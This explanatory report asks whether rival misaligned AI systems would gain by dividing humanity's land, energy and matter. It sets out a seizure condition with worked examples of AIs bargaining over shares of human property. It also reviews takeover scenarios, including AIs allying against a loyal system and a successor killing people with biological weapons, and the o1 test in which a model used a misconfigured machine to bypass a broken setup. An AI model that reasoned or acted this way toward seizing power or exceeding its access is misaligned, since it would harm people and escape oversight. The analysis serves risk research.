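# Would rival AI systems find humanity's land, energy and matter worth dividing?

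## When humanity would be worth dividing

Some AI safety researchers worry that powerful AI systems with different goals could settle their differences by dividing up what people now own. The idea comes from diplomatic history, in which strong states have sometimes avoided war with each other by each taking part of a weaker neighbour, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland between 1772 and 1795. AI systems would have a reason to do the same only if they would gain more from human-held resources (the land, energy flows, materials and built capital that people own or use) than they would lose by taking them.

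An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, compares AI systems to colonial powers. It describes a tribe whose territory two industrial nations both want. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one trap the other in return for protection. But the two nations' envoys meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe. In those meetings the scheme comes out, better counter-offers follow, and the nations end up conspiring against the tribe. The essay predicts that AI systems would shut humans out in much the same way, because they could negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with people.

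The story depends on both nations wanting what the tribe has. Colonisers had travelled a long way to get it. An AI system that could mine asteroids and build solar collectors in orbit might not bother to take humanity's resources. Its skill at bargaining with rivals would then hardly matter to people on Earth.

### Rival AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), describes the kind of system at issue, a human-level AI that pursues high-level goals on its own by making long-term plans and carrying them out in the real world. Such a system might run a firm for years, buying electricity and chips and hiring contractors. Salib and Goldstein expect these systems to be misaligned by default, meaning they would pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A superintelligence would outdo the best humans at nearly every mental task.

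There would be several powerful AI systems mostly because several companies are building them. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind, and a Chinese company trails them. Each developer trains its own systems, and if training goes wrong, it may go wrong in different ways. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, two misaligned systems have allied against a third that is loyal to its American developers. The allies put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they would probably lose an open war. The loyal system could probably win one, but it does not want to cause the death and destruction that winning would involve. These systems are rivals as this report uses the term, meaning two or more powerful systems with different goals, none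 of which can overpower the rest without heavy losses.

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it. In the discussion under the essay, he says that he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and that he suspects a single system could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. That system would then decide what to do with all the resources, without having to divide them with rivals.

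Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares, thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He argues that a system that expands a few days sooner than its enemies may end up with a much larger share of the total, even though AI systems as a group would gain almost nothing in the long run by expanding that much sooner. So a power station that a lone superintelligence would hardly notice could be well worth seizing for a system at war with its equals.

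### The condition for taking

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes on AI risk, gave the basic comparison in 2010. She wrote that, at first glance, creatures strong enough to take people's property would do so if it was worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than what its owner would produce with it. A worker might be safe while their output is hard to replace. But the creatures would gain more by killing the worker once a machine can immediately take over and use the worker's resources so much better that the improvement covers the cost of both the theft and the replacement.

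Grace's comparison describes one powerful AI dealing with one person. She went on to argue that a law against theft might hold in a large group of agents, because those who help rob the weak have to worry that they could be robbed next.

With rivals, the comparison has to cover a share of the spoils and the danger from the other takers as well. The notation for this is this reference's own, not Grace's. AI system *i* gains by joining a division of human-held resources when

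s·V − C − D > T

with every term in the same units and valued by the system's own goals.

| Term | Meaning for system *i* | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| s | Its share of what the AI systems take | Historical partitions; experiments in which AI agents compete or bargain |
| V | Value of everything they take | Physical measurement of what humans hold; theories of AI goals |
| C | Its own cost of seizing, including the damage done | Engineering costs; the history of conquest |
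| D | Added danger to its own holdings | Game theory; the history of property and law |
| T | Trade with humans that it gives up | Economic models; historical choices between trading with people and taking their land |

Expert estimates and scenarios bear on all five terms at once, but less directly, because they mostly reflect people's overall judgments of the other evidence.

D is the harm an AI system risks by setting a precedent that could later be used against it. Robin Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* illustrates this with a revolt of short people against tall ones, after which blond people might be the next target. D can also be negative. Soares points out that a humanity which has built one superintelligence could build another, so a system that takes people's chips and factories removes a future competitor. Christiano thinks this matters little once AI systems are very powerful,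 because guarding against humans would then take them almost no effort. It would matter more for weaker systems in the early years.

T is only what the system would lose if its trade with people stopped, not the whole output of the human economy. It therefore excludes anything the system could make as easily for itself. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, which would reduce T to zero.

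Suppose two systems, A and B, could seize human-held resources worth a total of 100 to either one and split them equally, so s is 0.5. Each would lose 15 in seizing them and another 10 from the added danger. A's trade with humans is worth 20. For A, the left side is 50 − 15 − 10 = 25, which is more than 20, so A gains 5 by joining. If the danger rises from 10 to 20, perhaps because A learns that other systems punish systems that steal, the left side falls to 15 and A does better by continuing to trade.

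That may not save the humans. Suppose B faces the same costs and the same higher danger but hardly trades with people, so that its T is only 2. An equal split still leaves B with a gain of 13, and B can give up part of that gain to get A to agree. If A takes 60 and B takes 40, A gets 60 − 15 − 20 = 25, compared with trade worth 20, and B gets 40 − 15 − 20 = 5, compared with 2, so both gain. When rivals can bargain freely over shares, they can find a split that benefits both if V exceeds the sum of their costs, dangers and lost trade, which here is 100 against 92. One reluctant system protects people only if winning its agreement would use up the others' gains, or if the rivals cannot trust each other to keep to the split.

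The condition compares joining a division with a world in which nobody takes anything. If B will seize human property whatever A does, then A, the reluctant system, loses its trade anyway and gains by joining if its share is worth more than the extra cost and danger of taking part. With the equal split and the higher danger, A would then join for a gain of 15, even though it would have preferred that no one start. Salib and Goldstein model a similar problem between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, under present law, each side does best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict harms both.

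Even if A would gain from joining the division, it should not join if the same effort would bring a larger gain elsewhere. Suppose A has 15 units of machinery and energy to use this year, and using them to build an asteroid mine would bring a net gain of 8. Joining the division in the first example would bring a gain of only 5, so A should build the mine.

Soares objects that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere rather than choosing between them, since the only test is whether a source yields more energy than it takes to reach. He is right about a system with machinery to spare. A system that keeps doubling its stock of machines will eventually use the poorer sites too, provided they still yield a net gain in energy. Better sites in space would therefore delay its taking of human-held resources but not prevent it. The length of the delay depends on how fast the machines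 multiply and how much of their effort space can absorb. Rivalry complicates this, because a system in a race may not be able to wait for the best site.

### Three outcomes

Arguments about whether AI systems would "take our resources" often conflate three futures. The AI systems might leave humans alone, take most human property but let the owners live, or kill people as a side effect of expansion, without seeking their property.

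In AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes an outcome in which humanity is left alone. The world is large, he says, so people could let misaligned AIs collect resources elsewhere, for instance by giving them Jupiter. Both sides would do better than in a war, which uses up resources on weapons and destroys much else. The AI Futures Project's scenario ends in a similar deal. The two misaligned systems care little for Earth and leave it to the loyal system. They take 50 and 25 percent of space, and the remaining 25 percent goes to the loyal system, which serves the United States and its allies.

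Humans in that story give up most of the accessible resources, meaning everything an AI system could reach and use on Earth or in space, but they keep almost everything they already hold. They also have a powerful system on their side when the AIs strike the bargain, so the story is weak support for the idea that rival AIs would leave people alone if all of them were indifferent to people.

The condition for taking applies most directly to dispossession, in which people lose most of what they own but survive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes loss of power from loss of life. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than payments or trades with humans that the AIs largely honour. After a takeover, an AI with a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might boil the oceans but house the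 survivors in a shelter. People could also lose most of their influence without a seizure, if machines gradually displaced them from paid work and from the institutions that depend on people.

AI systems could kill people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, without any interest in human property. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists among the book's main premises that a superintelligence would almost surely want something whose pursuit happens to destroy humanity. A system that captured most of the Sun's light would freeze the Earth, whether or not it wanted the land. Christiano considers ordinary industrial damage to the climate a more likely cause of death.

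Even an AI system that found human-held resources not worth seizing might make the planet unliveable with its factories. Whether it did would depend on how much it would lose by expanding carefully and how much it would accept losing for people's sake. Greenblatt thinks the loss would be small, probably less than a month's delay, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive would usually be enough. He makes an exception for AI systems that are in a massive industrial race and cannot coordinate. Any one that slowed down to protect humans might lose a substantial fraction of its resources to the others, so each might be willing to spare people only if the rest did too.

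The three outcomes can also follow one another. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American and a Chinese system, both misaligned, avoid a war by jointly designing a successor that serves the goals of both. For a while people live on a generous basic income while robot factories fill special economic zones and parts of the ocean. Then the successor gets permission to build in areas reserved for humans, and for about three months it expands around them. It finds the remaining people an impediment and deliberately kills them with biological weapons, so their deaths are not a side effect of its expansion. The AIs' goals don't have to change for this to happen. Seizing resources gets easier as the robots multiply, people have less and less to sell to the robot economy, and the empty land runs out. Dividing humanity's resources might therefore become worthwhile within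 a few years, even if it wasn't at first.

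## Measurements of what humans hold

How much AI systems could gain from dividing humanity's resources depends first on how much humans hold. People farm almost half of the world's habitable land, but they use a tiny fraction of the energy and matter that more advanced industry could reach.

| What people hold | Amount | Compared with | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 48 million km² | Habitable land, about 109 million km² | 44% |
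| Farmland | 48 million km² | Earth's whole surface, 511 million km² | 9% |
| Energy supply | 19 terawatts | Sunlight reaching Earth, 174,000 terawatts | 1 part in 9,000 |
| Energy supply | 19 terawatts | The Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 part in 20 trillion |
| Human-made objects | 1.1 trillion tonnes | Asteroid belt, 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes | 1 part in 2 million |
| Human-made objects | 1.1 trillion tonnes | Mercury, 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes | 1 part in 300 million |
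| Human-made objects | 1.1 trillion tonnes | Earth, 6.0 × 10²¹ tonnes | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Human bodies | 420 million tonnes | Asteroid belt | 1 part in 6 billion |
| Human bodies | 420 million tonnes | Mercury | 1 part in 800 billion |
| Human bodies | 420 million tonnes | Earth | 1 part in 14 trillion |

### Land and energy

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) counts 16 million square kilometres of cropland and 32 million of pasture. Forest covers another 40.5 million, and the remaining 41.5 million is mostly desert, ice and built-up land. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) defines habitable land as everything except glaciers (10 percent of all land) and deserts and other barren ground (14 percent). The farmed share is somewhat uncertain because it is hard to tell how much open range people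 graze. States also claim almost all the forest and desert, so in law humans hold nearly all the land outside Antarctica.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or an average of about 19 terawatts. Fossil fuels supplied 86 percent of it.

Earth's share of sunlight follows from two lengths. The Sun's light spreads out evenly, so by the time it reaches Earth's orbit it covers a sphere whose radius *d* is 149.6 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with a radius *R* of 6,378 kilometres. (Both lengths are NASA figures.) The share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

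πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,378 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth therefore catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* gives the Sun's total output as 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts. A Macmillan textbook's figure for the sunlight Earth receives in a day works out to 172,000 terawatts, about 1 percent lower.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same share in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A superintelligence would give up that share of the Sun's energy if it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors but left a gap for Earth's light. Whether it would give up even that much depends on its goals.

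Energy statistics leave out the largest energy flow that people control, the sunlight on their fields. If farmland gets an average share of the sunlight reaching Earth, its share is about 16,000 terawatts, more than 800 times the world's energy supply, though clouds and air stop roughly half of it. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the rest into electricity would produce some 1,600 terawatts. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. People use a great deal of land to get a small amount of energy as food, so an AI system that wanted energy on Earth would find their fields far more attractive than their power stations.

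An AI economy could grow a lot before it needed farmland, though. By the same reckoning, solar panels on the world's 20 million square kilometres of barren land could supply almost 700 terawatts, about 35 times what humanity uses today. States own this land, but hardly anyone lives on it.

### Matter

The mass of human-made objects overtook the dry mass of all living things in 2020, give or take six years. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated both at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. They counted solid objects still in use and left out waste. People were adding 30 billion tonnes a year, and the total had been doubling about every 20 years.

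Most of this mass is concrete, gravel and sand. If it were rock spread evenly over the world's land, it would make a layer about 3 millimetres thick. Earth's crust has 23 million times as much mass, so an AI system that needed raw material could dig for it instead. Built capital is valuable because of the form people have given it, so its weight is a poor measure of what it would be worth to anyone else.

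The figure for the asteroid belt's mass rests on measurements of gravity. Pitjeva and Pitjev, in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018), added the masses of the 301 largest asteroids to an estimate for a ring of smaller bodies, which they inferred from the motions of planets and spacecraft. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (2026) gives the total as 2.39 × 10²¹ kilograms, to within 20 percent, with 39 percent of it in Ceres. Mercury has well over a hundred times the mass of the whole belt, according to Nave's *Mercury Data*. The planet is a common candidate for the raw material of a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that would capture most of its light.

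Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since they are made of atoms it can use for something else. But human bodies would not provide much matter. They weigh about 420 million tonnes in all, as Daily Maverick (2025) reported from work led by Lior Greenspoon, Elad Noor and Ron Milo. An earlier estimate in Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals* was 390 million tonnes. The Greenspoon team's *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) gives a total of 1.1 billion tonnes for humans and all domesticated mammals, about a thousandth of the mass of what people have built.

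### Burning the biosphere

Soares suggests a more specific reason an AI might consume the living world: it would make good fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that area, though he says he had not redone the calculation for years.

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo found in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, a figure uncertain by a factor of 1.7 either way. Doubling the carbon gives the dry mass, about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dry plant matter releases roughly 18 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so the whole biosphere would yield 2.0 × 10²² joules. The Sun delivers 1.5 × 10²² joules to Earth each day. For the whole planet, the ratio of biosphere energy to daily sunlight is therefore about 1.3 rather than 10.

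Soares was talking about a square metre, however, and life is very unevenly spread. The oceans cover 71 percent of the planet but hold only about 6 billion tonnes of the carbon, whereas the land holds 470 billion. Living matter on land stores about 155 megajoules per square metre of habitable land. An average square metre of Earth gets 29 megajoules of sunlight a day above the atmosphere and about half as much at ground level. The ratio of stored energy to a day's sunlight is therefore about 5 using the first figure and about 10 using the second. Soares remembered correctly, at least for ordinary green land, and the ratio would be higher in a forest. A real harvest would yield less, since much of the mass is in roots and living matter is about half water.

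An AI could burn the biomass on land only once. This would release about 28 years of the world's current energy supply, which would be worth a lot to an industry of today's size. An industry that already caught all the sunlight reaching Earth would collect the same energy in little more than a day, and a finished Dyson swarm would collect it in about 44 millionths of a second.

Christiano's reply to Soares called the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error compared with the resources needed to keep Earth liveable. The measurements support him only where the industry is already very large, because 28 years of fuel would matter a great deal to a system that had not yet built its own solar collectors. Even that system would have to cut, dry and carry the fuel, and solar panels in a desert might serve it better.

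### The first years

Comparisons with the Sun and the asteroid belt assume an industry that can use them, and nobody has built one. Today's AI systems run on company-owned chips in company-owned buildings, with electricity from public grids. People also own the mines that supply the copper and the ports that ship it. If we count only the resources a machine could use this year, humans hold close to 100 percent.

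The World Bank valued the world's produced capital, which includes buildings, machinery, infrastructure and urban land, at about 360 trillion dollars in 2018. AI systems would have no use for much of it, such as bedrooms and school halls. The part they would need most is small and concentrated in a few places. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the rest. New plants in the United States have since reduced Taiwan's share somewhat. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on such chips. Building a rival chip industry from nothing would require reproducing decades of work by thousands of suppliers.

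How fast the human share shrinks depends on how fast the machines multiply. Suppose AI systems start with machines worth a hundredth of all human capital, and their stock doubles every year while the human stock stays the same. If they could seize all human capital intact on the first day, they would save more than six and a half years of growth. After fourteen years, their stock would be about 160 times the human one, and seizing the same property would save them only about three days of growth.

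Human-made mass currently doubles only about every 20 years, so the same fourteen doublings would take 280 years at that pace. Growing from today's human-made mass to the mass of the asteroid belt would take 21 doublings. People who say that humanity holds a tiny share of what AI systems could use are therefore describing a world many doublings from now, and how many years away that is depends on engineering. Even the three days could matter to a system in the kind of war Christiano describes.

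Even an AI system that expects to own the Sun one day may need Earth's resources first. The online essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced AI would eventually take the Sun apart for its mass and energy. It notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and suggests that Earth's resources would probably be enough to power the computing needed to work out how to dismantle the Sun.

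The first year would not necessarily be the best time to take them. An early system would need people to run the power stations and repair the chip factories, so it would lose much of the value of a seizure if they stopped working. It would also have few robots to carry out the seizure. In the condition for taking, V is largest relative to the system's own holdings when the cost of seizing, C, and the value of trade with people, T, are also large.

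### What rivals could split

Land is easy to divide. Two halves of a wheat plain yield about as much as the whole, and rivals can mark the boundary on a map, as Poland's neighbours did when they partitioned it. Ore can be divided by the tonne. Solar panels in a desert can be divided almost perfectly, because each one works without the others.

Fossil fuels are harder to divide, since most users live far from the wells. The Energy Institute reports that India imports 86 percent of the oil it consumes, Europe 75 percent and China 73 percent. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026 showed how much importers depend on a few sea routes. A system that took an oilfield as its share would gain little if a rival held the strait. Splitting an electricity grid would also cause a loss, because regions that share a grid can cover for each other's failures.

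A chip supply chain may be worth almost nothing in pieces. If one system took the factories in Taiwan and the other took ASML, the first could not replace or properly service its lithography machines, and the second would have machines but nowhere to use them. In the earlier example, two rivals divided resources worth 100 at a combined cost of 92. If 40 of that 100 were a chip industry that stopped working once divided, V would fall to 60, and no split of the remainder would leave both better off than if they had taken nothing.

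Rival AI systems could avoid the loss from splitting the chip industry by running it together and sharing its output, since finished chips are as easy to divide as tonnes of ore. But each would then depend on the other to keep supplying its part for years. Fighting over the industry would be worse than splitting it, because bombing would destroy a chip factory, though not a copper deposit, and the factory's human owners might disable the machines before anyone could capture them.

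In the first years, then, the human property that rival AI systems would want most is also the hardest to divide. That obstacle disappears once they can build their own chip factories, and much of what people still hold then is land, which is easy to divide.

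## Theories of why an AI would want every available resource

The value of a wheat field to an AI system depends on the system's goals, and nobody knows what goals a misaligned system would have. Some writers on AI risk argue that this uncertainty hardly matters, because almost any goal would be easier to reach with more land, energy and matter. They call the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means instrumental convergence. If they are right, V in the condition for taking is above zero for nearly every system, although it may still be too small to cover the costs.

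### From any goal to more resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He was answering people who assumed that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot that only wants to play chess. It needs computing power to run its programs, and with more money it could buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also rather have resources sooner than later, because it could use them for longer and stop others from using them. A system with rivals might seize a copper mine it hardly needs so that a competitor doesn't get it.

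The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. He combined it with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI would not come to care about people just by getting smarter. The argument assumes that an AI system has a goal it has not fully achieved and picks the actions it expects to serve that goal best. Almost every action uses energy, matter or computing power, so a system with more of them can do everything it could before and more. Unless its goal gives it a reason to hold back, it will take more resources whenever it would gain more than it lost by doing so.

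Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. Pi has no last digit, so in many situations the AI would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. People might threaten its work, and their bodies are also physical resources.

### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and it divides a stock of resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its action may use them up, preserve them or produce more. Anything a region yields goes into the common stock, so the agent can spend it anywhere at the next step. When the agent stops, it values the final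 state of each region separately and adds up the results:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and Uᵢ is the value the agent puts on that state. The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region.

Suppose also that the agent can do something in the human region that produces new resources and gives back everything it used, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If those new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan involves extracting resources from the human region. An agent that cares a little about the region still extracts resources if its gain elsewhere is more than Δu, the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states the region could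 be in.

Their illustration is a toy world in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of three 0s but not about a neighboring human region of three bits. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn one of its own 0s to flip another, and it ends with a single 1. If it burns all three human bits, it can flip all three of its 0s and end with three 1s, a gain of 2. The agent would therefore need to value the intact human region at 2 or more before it might leave it alone.

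An agent that cares about the human region may still change it. In this toy world, an agent that likes 1s in that region will turn bits there into 1s and burn the rest, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that AIs would ignore people because there is so much more energy elsewhere. They reply that an agent can use both sources, a point Soares later repeated in his essay. They think it implausible that stripping the human region would take more resources than it yields, given how much energy the biosphere holds.

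The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent optimises perfectly and can foresee the results of every plan. It also assumes that the agent values only the final state and is therefore indifferent to delay, so the model cannot predict whether the agent would mine asteroids first and farmland a century later. The model includes other powerful agents only as part of a region whose reactions the agent can already predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this last limit, which is important here because the terms D and s in the condition for taking describe rivals who might retaliate or bargain.

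Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, counting how many goals would lead an agent to seek power. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, as does *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Imagine an agent that can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one possible future, or enter a room that leads to four. If we shuffle the rewards among the five futures at random, the room leads to the best one four times out of five. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the agent does best to keep more options open. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

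### The Sun and the $77

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay for MIRI disputes the view that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. It compares sunlight to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, who had about 170 billion dollars. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is 77 dollars. Arnault will not give someone 77 dollars just because he is rich. Even if he gave his money away at random in gifts of that size, he probably wouldn't fund any particular thing, because he would run out after fewer than three billion gifts and there are far more things than that to spend 77 dollars on.

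Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault refutes only the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large, and Yudkowsky himself claims no more for it. An AI that gained from every extra watt and cared nothing for people would not leave a gap in its solar collectors, because it would do slightly worse with one. But Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars on an expensive cookie if he wanted it, and an AI that cared about people even slightly could just as easily leave them the sunlight.

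The comparison also makes taking resources look as if it has no downside. Arnault keeps his 77 dollars by doing nothing, and the AI in the example already owns a complete shell of collectors around the Sun. A system that had to seize the sunlight from people who were using it, while rivals watched, would also incur C and D. A share of 4.5 parts in 10 billion would then justify only a very small risk.

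### Goals that level off

How much risk an AI would take to gain resources depends on whether its goal is insatiable. An AI whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use more computing power, but one whose goal is to keep a single museum in good repair needs very few resources, and beyond some point more would hardly help it.

Suppose humans hold one unit of resources. A system can try to take it, but if the attempt fails, the system loses everything it has. The table gives the largest chance of failure that each of three kinds of system would accept. The first gains the same amount from every unit. The second gains less from each additional unit. With R units, it achieves R/(R + 10) of the most it could ever achieve, which is half with 10 units and 99 percent with 1,000. The third gains nothing beyond 100 units.

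| Units the system already holds | Value keeps rising | Value levels off | Value stops at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 101,000 | None |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | None |

An AI system's goal makes little difference while it has few resources. A system with 10 units would take a serious risk to get the one unit humans hold, even if its needs were modest, because it has not yet met them. With a million units, a system whose value levels off as it gains resources would accept only a hundred-thousandth of the risk that an insatiable system would. But it would still take the humans' unit if doing so carried no risk and used no resources, because its value never quite stops rising.

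In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the convergence argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, a system already certain of success has no use for another power station.

Rivals make it hard for a system to be certain that it will have enough resources. Suppose a system needs only 100 units and holds 1,000, but could lose 950 in a war. It would then have only 50, and would value one more unit as much as ever. A system with modest goals and dangerous rivals may therefore arm itself much as an ambitious one would.

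Yudkowsky gives several reasons why at least one AI would be insatiable. He argues that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that easygoing systems are less profitable because they give up on hard problems. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the software o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured computer that was running the test, and used it to start the software and print the answer.

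He also argues that an AI content with "good enough" results might not stay that way, since building a more ambitious successor could be the easiest way to get them. And if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one may be a want that a little more energy can always help satisfy.

The o1 test is good evidence that training for hard tasks produces persistence, but a system can persistently pursue a limited goal. The chess program Stockfish, another of Yudkowsky's examples, contests every pawn, but a second chessboard wouldn't help it win. His point about the hundred wants is more persuasive, because one open-ended want would be enough to make an AI seek every available resource, even if the other ninety-nine were modest.

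One expansive AI among many might be enough to threaten people, just as Elon Musk kept working after becoming rich, although many people would stop after earning a million dollars. But the expansive AI would need its rivals to let it proceed. If they are indifferent to humans and have all they need, it could probably get their consent with a small concession, and they would have little reason to ask for a share of human property. They would be harder to persuade if they feared what it would do with the extra strength, and they might then defend human property to keep a dangerous rival from taking it.

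### Objections from philosophers

Bostrom argues that because resources would be useful to an AI, it would probably pursue them. Gallow thinks this does not follow. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and stockpile resources on the way.

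Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigning a random value to every complete way the world could turn out. These values represent her desires. The outcomes include what Sia herself does, so if she likes calculating pi, she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to dismantle humanity. Gallow proves that, for any two actions, Sia's desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

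When Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices, he does find some biases. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or even towards staying alive. If surviving a round of Russian roulette gave Sia another choice, and refusing to play ended the game, she would be more likely to play.

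Gallow's result shows that complete ignorance about an AI's goals doesn't justify predicting that it will seize resources. It is a much weaker guide to what real systems will do, because a desire that gives an unrelated random value to every possible history of the world is nothing like a desire to cure cancer or run a profitable firm. Developers select for ordinary goals like these, and money and electricity are useful for most of them. Gallow concludes that the dangers call for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

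*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to get round his objection by treating people's power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, so the argument needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. But the paper concedes that it establishes only the direction of the incentive, and that without a size this is "an incentive, not a prediction". The size is needed to decide whether V exceeds the costs.

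In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many AIs would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. He denies that anyone has established this. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

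He challenges Turner's theorem with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in different ways and can never leave. In the earlier example, if Dreamland had 100 states and the room had four, the best future would lie in Dreamland about 96 percent of the time. The theorem would then imply that most agents would choose to go there. If we reply that a clever agent would see all this sheep-counting as one outcome, we are no longer counting states, and the argument that agents will resist being switched off depends on counting them.

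Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. His upbringing gave him his values, and training could likewise give an AI its values.

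This is a good objection to the theorem, but it leaves open how well training works. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, since a misaligned system could understand morality well and give the same answer. His argument also applies less to a partial division of human property than to the permanent ruin of humanity, because two AI firms that split a region's copper mines would need far fewer vices than one that set out to rule the world.

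Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis. He represents an agent's position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one position's set includes everything in another's and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. If that set is larger in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, though he admits that the claim is considerably idealised.

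Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any outcome it likes and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any outcome's chance to one half and leave the others at one sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because the second leaves a one in six chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of one half rather than one third. We cannot say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goal.

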